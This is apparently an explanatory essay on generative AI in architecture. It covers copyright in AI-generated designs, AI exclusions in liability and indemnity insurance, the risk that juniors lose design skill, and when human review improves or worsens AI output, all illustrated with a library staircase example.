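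Copyright affects how much control an architect keeps after the design is finished. An architect who owns the copyright in her drawings can license a council to build one library from them, and object if another firm reuses them for a second. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that US copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that a prompt alone generally gives the user too little control over the result to count as its author. An architect who uses a generated facade unchanged may therefore be unable to stop others from copying it. If she sketched it first and redrew it afterwards, she has a much better claim to what she added, and her decision records would help to prove her contribution.

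### Insurance for an AI-assisted mistake

Professional indemnity insurance covers claims that an architect's negligence caused a loss. Americans usually call it professional liability or errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers paid for AI-related losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Under such a policy, if an architect copies a wrong stair width from a chatbot, the insurer would normally treat the mistake like any other.

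Insurers have begun to write exclusions for generative AI. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. These policies cover risks such as injuries to visitors and are separate from professional indemnity. One form, CG 40 47, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Narrower versions exclude only some kinds of harm (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

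Insurance exclusions for generative AI may affect contractors before they affect architects. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, though the number of policies may differ. If a contractor's insurer refuses to pay for an injury because AI was involved, the injured person has more reason to sue the architect.

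The insurer Berkley has written a broader exclusion that extends to errors and omissions (E&O) policies, which are closer to an architect's own cover. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) says Berkley calls it "absolute". National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the wording, which excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity". An architect whose policy has this clause could lose cover for a claim over a beam because the structural engineer used AI, even if she never did.

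The law firm Haynes Boone quotes another policy, which excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. This clause doesn't extend to the engineer's software, but it could apply even when the insured's own use of AI has only a very weak link to the loss. An insurer might try to refuse a claim about the staircase because a language model had drafted the letter sent with the drawings. A court might reject that argument, but the architect would have to pay a lawyer to make the case. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

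It isn't clear how many architects have AI exclusions in their insurance policies. Rough Notes' *AI exclusions* names AIG, Berkley, Chubb, Great American and QBE as insurers that have developed AI restrictions. AIG and a Berkley company also appear in the directory of architects' and engineers' insurers in NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025), but the listing doesn't show that either puts an exclusion in architects' policies.

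Reports on the architects' insurance market mostly describe insurers asking questions about AI. In the 2025 survey of insurers that NSPE ran with the AIA and the American Council of Engineering Companies, most underwriters were not yet using AI as a criterion, but had begun asking firms how they supervise and review AI-assisted work. *Architects & engineers professional liability (A&E)*, a note from the broker Lockton, reports stable terms in 2026 and close scrutiny of firms' AI use and controls. In the US, Araullo's *Most A&E liability insurers plan rate hikes in 2026* (2026) reports that 73% of 15 insurers planned modest increases, with AI among the reasons alongside claim costs and the economy. In the UK, Howden's *Covering all angles* (2026) describes new insurers entering the market and premiums falling. Haynes Boone says that AI exclusions may be negotiable. A British practice is in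 a good position to negotiate them while insurers are competing for its business.

Removing a visible exclusion may not restore full cover. The law firm Fenwick, writing mainly about technology companies' policies, warns that insurers can also reduce cover by narrowing definitions in the basic policy. For an architect, the definition of "professional services" is worth checking.

Cover may also depend on whether the insurer attributes a loss to a person or to software. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, summarise a report on this by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the Lloyd's insurance market. They write that an E&O underwriter may cover a person's failure to notice a language model's error, but not a loss caused by a fault in the firm's own systems or software. The wrong staircase could fit either description. If J. Reid reviewed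 it and missed the mistake, that looks like human error. If an agent changed the model overnight and nobody looked, the insurer has a better argument that the software failed. A decision record could therefore help with the insurance claim, even though it also shows who missed the mistake.

AI can also repeat one mistake across many projects. Suppose an office's specification tool puts the same faulty clause into the specifications for five buildings, each of which costs £300,000 to repair. The office's insurance policy pays up to £1 million per claim, and the office pays the first £10,000 of each. If the insurer treats the losses as five claims, the office pays £50,000. If it treats them as one claim for £1.5 million, the office pays £500,000. The Lloyd's report warns that policy terms for grouping losses into one claim could be difficult to apply to a repeated AI error, so an office that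 uses one tool on every project should ask its broker how its policy would treat such losses before renewing it.

Francis-Pike and colleagues expect firms with good controls to get better prices and terms, because underwriters have started asking for evidence of AI policies, staff training and human review. Most of the American underwriters surveyed in 2025 weren't yet using AI as a criterion, so this is more a forecast than a description of architects' premiums. These questions are still a good reason to write a policy that the office actually follows. An office that tells its insurer an architect checks every AI output creates a new problem for itself if its files show otherwise.

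Timing is another difficulty, because professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the architect did the work. The law firm Browne Jacobson points out in *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* that years can pass between a mistake and a claim. In England, if the council and the architect sign the library's appointment as a deed, the council generally has 12 years to sue for breach of it. A staircase designed in 2026 under a policy that doesn't mention AI could lead to a claim in 2036 under a policy that excludes it. The architect can't buy 2036 cover today, but she can check each renewal for new AI wording, ask whether it applies to past work, and keep the staircase record for as long as someone could sue over the stairs.

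## Keeping enough skill to overrule the tool

J. Reid could write down 28 risers before opening the agent's answer because Reid had already designed staircases. Architects usually learn this in their first years in an office, by drawing stairs, filling in door schedules, looking up code clauses and redrawing whatever a senior colleague has marked in red. Offices are giving a growing share of that work to AI. This may cause little trouble for some years, since the people checking the output learned their trade without it. But when they retire, their successors may have designed very few staircases themselves, even if they have checked hundreds.

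An architect in 2045 could have the authority to reject a staircase but not know enough to see that she should. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem an irony of automation, according to *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). When machines take over the routine tasks and leave people the exceptions, people no longer practise the judgement that the exceptions require.

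Many British architects expect this to happen. In RIBA's 2026 survey, 61% agreed that AI will make it harder for early-career professionals to gain essential skills and experience, according to the press text that CIC reproduced. The survey recorded opinions and did not test juniors' skills. In the same survey, 59% expected AI to reduce staff numbers across the profession, though RIBA sees no clear evidence of sector-wide cuts so far. If offices hire fewer juniors, some people will miss the whole apprenticeship, not just the parts that AI took over.

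The loss of practice matters most for work such as filling in fire ratings, where a junior architect has to find out which walls hold back fire and why. It matters less for renumbering doors, which teaches very little.

### What people say about their own dependence

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Respondents also said they spent less effort producing material and more checking it and fitting it into their work.

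This could mean that trust in AI makes people careless, or that people sensibly think less about tasks the AI does well, such as alphabetizing a door schedule. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations or show that anyone lost skill.

Zhang and Xu (2024), in *The paradox of self-efficacy and technological dependence*, surveyed 348 Chinese university students and analysed the 200 valid responses. The more often students used AI, the more confident and efficient they felt, but also the more dependent on it. ArchUp's *Who Leads the Design?* suggests on this basis that young architects may feel more skilled while their ability to design without the tool gets worse. That may be true, but Zhang and Xu relied on students' own reports and did not test how they performed without AI.

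### What remains without the tool

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how people performed after AI help was taken away. In the better controlled of their two experiments with fractions, 667 online participants in the US first tried three easy problems alone. About half then did 11 more with help from GPT-5, which already had the solutions, while the others did the same 11 without AI. Finally, everyone tried three problems without AI. After exclusions, the people who had used AI solved 71% of these and the control group solved 77%.

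The gap was much larger in the earlier experiment, at 57% against 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few practice problems. Weak participants in the AI group could have the AI solve those problems, so more of them probably stayed in the experiment. People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems in that experiment. In the later one, the difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance.

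The results of the later experiment varied with how people said they had used the AI:

| Main use of AI | Share of AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI available | n/a | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints may have been more able or more determined to begin with, so we can't conclude that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is safe. The people who ignored the AI probably did start with such an advantage, because they did better than the control group although neither group used it. The groups had similar scores on the first three problems, but three easy problems are a crude test of these differences.

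Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI. Students with unrestricted access later did worse without the AI than students who had never had it. A version that guided students through the problems largely prevented this.

The fraction experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour, which is too short for anyone to lose an established skill. The result more likely arose because the control group had just practised 11 problems, while many of the others had just copied answers. It therefore has little relevance to an architect who has designed staircases for twenty years, and much more to a junior who has never designed one and risks missing the practice.

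Other studies that removed the tool found conflicting effects on what people could do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. Barcaui found that students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained a week later, and it was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had asked it to write text for them lost their gains once it was removed.

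A randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm. Participants worked on a business problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it unaided. Less-educated people who had used AI did modestly better. But the questions came straight after the task and covered the same problem, so they tested understanding of that problem more than the ability to solve a new one.

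Doing worse without the tool doesn't necessarily mean that a person has lost skill. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), people who used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days did better than a control group, then fell back to the average level when they had to work alone. They showed no lasting gain and no clear loss of skill. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) is more worrying, because people who had never used a language model did better on later unaided tasks than people who had.

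The closest evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also reports on a study of several centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies. Unaided examinations found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of cases before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth. Other things may also have changed, so the AI may not be the cause. But the fall is harder to dismiss than a drop in fraction scores, because these were clinicians doing their own job.

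None of these studies tested architects. In the Worcester Polytechnic experiment, students' belief in their own creativity fell, but Xiao and colleagues had them work first alone and then with the tool. They would have needed a third round, without the tool, to measure whether using it had weakened the students' skills.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people scored higher on logic puzzles while using AI than they did afterwards without it. The finding is modest, but an office can use it now. A principal who has seen only a junior's AI-assisted drawings doesn't know what the junior can do alone.

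### What the architecture studios measured

Research in architecture schools sounds more reassuring, mainly because it doesn't measure whether people keep their skills. *The Impact of Generative AI on Architectural Design Education* (2026) reports that a studio group using AI did 14% better than a control group on form and aesthetics. The students had the tool while they produced that work, so the result doesn't show how well they could design without it.

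Elkhateeb and Mostafa (2026), in *AI Integration and Risk Identification in Advanced Architectural Design Studios*, go further and conclude that AI "does not diminish" students' critical thinking or design skills. They asked senior students to rate the probability and impact of 30 items from 1 to 5. They called an item an opportunity if its average probability was at least 3 and a threat otherwise. All 14 design skills counted as opportunities, with averages between 3.18 and 3.53.

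This method can't support the conclusion because it treats likely outcomes as good ones, so a likely harm would have counted as an opportunity. The averages are also only slightly above the middle of the scale, and nobody tested any skills.

Other studio research also relies on what students say. Gül, Delikanlı and colleagues (2025), in *Development and applications of Generative AI in architectural design studios*, studied how students in Istanbul studios saw their own creativity over three semesters. The first studio advertised its focus on AI, so it attracted students who were already interested. Kapsalis (2026), in *Gen-AI-tecture*, reports greater creative fluency and confidence among two small groups in Derby after a single 90-minute session. Such studies can show whether students like a tool, but not how much they learn while using it.

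Two studies in related subjects used students' marks or scores, not only their opinions. In the art and design courses in *Generative AI in creative education*, AI use had no stable link with final marks once the researchers allowed for students' earlier marks, though students whose work visibly included AI content tended to get lower marks for authorship. *Exploring of the impact of AI feedback on college students' critical thinking* found that design students who used AI for feedback later scored higher on critical thinking than students who didn't, allowing for their earlier scores. This is good evidence against the idea that AI always weakens thinking. But these students used AI to criticise their designs, which leaves them more of the work than asking it for a floor plan would.

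No one yet knows whether years of using generative AI tools make architects worse at designing without them. The review *Applications of Generative AI in Architectural Design Education* (2026) lists the lack of evidence on long-term effects on critical thinking and problem-solving as one of the most significant gaps in the field.

### Keeping up the practice

Schools are responding with workshops, electives and studio exercises. *An HCI Perspective on Sustainable GenAI Integration in Architectural Design Education* (Nguyen, 2026) observes that educators often have to choose among these based on their own beliefs about the technology. They have little else to go on, because evidence is so scarce.

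In a graduate seminar at the University at Buffalo, students researched a building element with and without AI and compared the two. They also recorded ten-minute videos talking through their decisions. Later they marked the weaknesses in an old project they had designed without AI and redeveloped its early stages with AI. *Between Assistance and Autonomy* (Chang and Khodadadi, 2026) reports early results from six students. One student reported sorting sources faster with AI but understanding less of the material, because the AI had done the preliminary reading.

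That student noticed the loss, perhaps because the assignment included a comparison. Someone who has only researched with AI couldn't make that comparison. But the seminar didn't test unaided design, so it can't show whether the exercises preserved any skill.

A later Buffalo studio asked students to map an architect's workflow, identify where AI could be used, and decide whether they wanted it there. *Graduate Studio Examines AI in Architecture* (Sheldon, 2026) reports that nearly all of them admitted they couldn't get the AI to produce exactly what they had imagined. This is mildly encouraging, because it means they had their own idea to compare with the output.

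Common Edge's *If Everybody's Using AI, What's an AI Design Studio For?* advises teachers to look for evidence, when grading, that students can prompt, curate, edit and direct the output. Those are useful skills, but a student could have all of them and still be unable to work out a staircase, so a school that also wants students to be able to design without the tool has to test that too.

Offices have even less evidence to guide them. The three measures below are reasonable inferences from the research on learning, but none of these studies tested them in an architecture office.

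| Measure | At the library | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided exercises | A junior works out the staircase from the storey height, then compares the result with the agent's | Takes paid time, and may feel like a school test |
| Explaining AI output | A senior changes one condition and asks the junior what else must change | A junior can recite an explanation that AI wrote |
| Time on site | The junior watches the contractor seal the ducts that cross the staircase wall | Depends on having a project under construction |

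A junior who has only memorised an explanation of a design will probably get stuck when a condition changes. Suppose the junior has explained the final staircase, which has 28 risers for a storey height of 4.2 metres, and the senior then says that the engineer can give back 300 mm of that height. The junior should work out that 26 risers of 150 mm are now enough and that the staircase gets 0.56 metres shorter, and might then ask whether the store room can have the space back.

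Half a day of such exercises a month takes 2 to 3% of a junior's working time. Some of the practice can also come from checks the office needs anyway. The architect spends ten hours independently working out the library's 40 safety-critical code answers. A junior could try each one first, then compare answers with her before either of them opens the tool's. She still has to work out every answer herself, because the junior will miss things, but the junior gets 40 practice problems with an expert's answer to each.

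The office can also set up the tool to ask juniors questions and give them hints while they are learning, and Bastani and colleagues' result is a good reason to do so. This is slower, and a junior with an afternoon deadline will want the answer, so the office has to allow for the extra time.

### When the reviewer makes the answer worse

So far the aim has been to keep architects skilled enough to overrule the tool. As the tool improves, architects may be wrong more often than it is, and overruling it could then make the building worse.

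The largest body of evidence on this is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations.

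The results of the 54 experiments in that second comparison varied widely. Leaving out the outliers reduced the loss to 0.20 but didn't remove it. The experiments mixed many tasks and measures, so the averages can't predict what happens when an architect checks fire ratings.

An earlier analysis by the same researchers suggests when the loss occurs. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination of people and AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on tasks where people were better than the AI. It did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations on tasks where the AI was better. Most of that research predates generative AI, but the pattern makes sense. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists ways people can make the results worse, such as rejecting correct advice because they don't understand it or intervening in tasks the AI already does better.

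The same reviewer can improve a weak tool's results but worsen a strong tool's. In an invented example, the reviewer corrects half of each tool's wrong answers but also replaces 4% of its right answers with wrong ones.

| Out of 100 code questions | Weaker tool | Stronger tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 80 | 95 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 10 | 2.5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3.2 | 3.8 |
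| Right after review | 86.8 | 93.7 |

A stronger tool makes fewer mistakes for the reviewer to correct, and more of the answers the reviewer might change are already right. The reviewer's changes can therefore start to do more harm than good even if the reviewer's skill stays the same, though a loss of skill would make this happen sooner.

The totals count every mistake equally, but a review that catches one missing fire rating can be worth having even when it lowers the number of right answers.

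The reviewer can also do less damage by treating a disagreement with the tool as a reason to check. If she thinks the escape door should be narrower than the tool says, she can put the drawing on hold and read the clause or ask the building control body. She can still reject the tool's answer, but she doesn't automatically replace it with her own guess.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work. They warn that this comparison is exploratory and doesn't prove that the division caused the better results. At the library, the architect might decide what each room is for and which walls must hold back fire, and software might check every door against those decisions. That seems a better use of her time than rechecking all forty doors after the software has checked them.

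### Who should have the last word

The strongest case for human control concerns the many architectural questions that no written rule answers. Common Edge's *Architects Will Not Be Replaced by Artificial Intelligence* points out that software can optimise only what someone has chosen to measure. If the goal is the most rentable area for the least structural cost, the software will produce dense, efficient buildings, whether or not they make good places.

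Where to put the library's children's corner is a choice of this kind, because the interests of parents with prams conflict with those of people who are reading. A better tool could predict how many people each position would annoy, and the council should want to know that. But the prediction wouldn't show whose comfort matters more, so the finding that people make a stronger AI's answers worse doesn't apply here in the same way.

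This shows that a person should choose, but not necessarily the architect. Common Edge assigns these judgements to the licensed architect, but the council represents the town and pays for the library, so it has a better claim to decide between parents and readers. The architect's job is to notice that there is a choice, explain the drawbacks of each option, and speak up for people the council has forgotten. That takes skill, because the children's corner looks already settled in a generated plan.

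Knowledge of the place is another argument for the architect. When the Buffalo studio asked an AI platform to imagine the city in 2050 or 2100, it repeatedly produced geodesic domes, high-speed transit and drone deliveries. The students knew Buffalo and saw at once that these designs could have been for any city. Their early attempts to train the AI on detailed information about a site also fell short, but they got better results by adding regional data and writing more careful prompts. This argument will therefore weaken as more local knowledge goes into the tool. It also applies to people other than architects, since the librarian may know the site better than anyone in the office.

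Common Edge also defends the architect's final say on grounds of accountability, because contracts, permits and insurance policies name a licensed architect. But legislators could make software companies share the liability. Accountability is also a good reason to give an architect the final say only while she has the skill to use it well. If she no longer understands staircases, her signature lets the council sue her but doesn't make the stairs any safer.

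In practice, the architect may not have time to check the tool's output independently. ArchUp argues that offices have people edit AI output because this saves time and fees, and that working quickly encourages them to accept the output rather than question it. This is an editorial opinion, and ArchUp gives no figures to support it. But if the library's fee doesn't cover independent checks, the architect will still approve the drawings on time, but only as a formality.

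The British architect Piers Taylor (2026) argues in *If AI can do most of what we think an architect does* that finding the tasks machines can't yet do and protecting them by regulation is "absolutely the wrong response", because architects have long confused producing drawings with architectural intelligence. He would presumably disagree with RIBA's campaign to reserve functions by law. Common Edge agrees that drawing was never the essence of architecture, but concludes that architects will keep their authority if they define themselves by judgement.

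Taylor is right that a list of protected tasks would soon be out of date. But his argument and Common Edge's both depend on architects keeping good judgement, which many of them developed by producing the drawings that both writers play down. Common Edge acknowledges part of this danger, warning that people may mistake fluency with the tools for professional competence.

Harpham puts this danger first in *The great brain robbery*, an opinion piece for AEC Magazine. He worries less about AI producing flawed designs than about fewer people having the experience to recognise the flaws. He compares architects with airline pilots, who must regularly practise flying by hand in case the automation fails. The comparison supports exercises done without AI, although airlines have to provide the training and architects' offices don't. Harpham himself proposes software that records the reasons behind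 a firm's past decisions, and he promotes a product called Skema as an example. A junior could learn from such a record why an earlier library had gentle stairs, but would still need practice to know when the reason no longer applies.

An office can check whether its architects still improve on the tool, at least for questions with a definite answer. Each time an architect overrules the tool on a building code question, someone looks up the answer and logs whether she was right. If she was right in 15 cases out of 20, her corrections are helping. If she was right in only 5, she should still stop drawings that worry her, but look up the answer before changing anything. The log won't include errors she never questioned, so the office would also need to plant a few to see whether she catches them. The log also won't show whether she was right about the children's corner, which the council can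 judge only after people have used the library.
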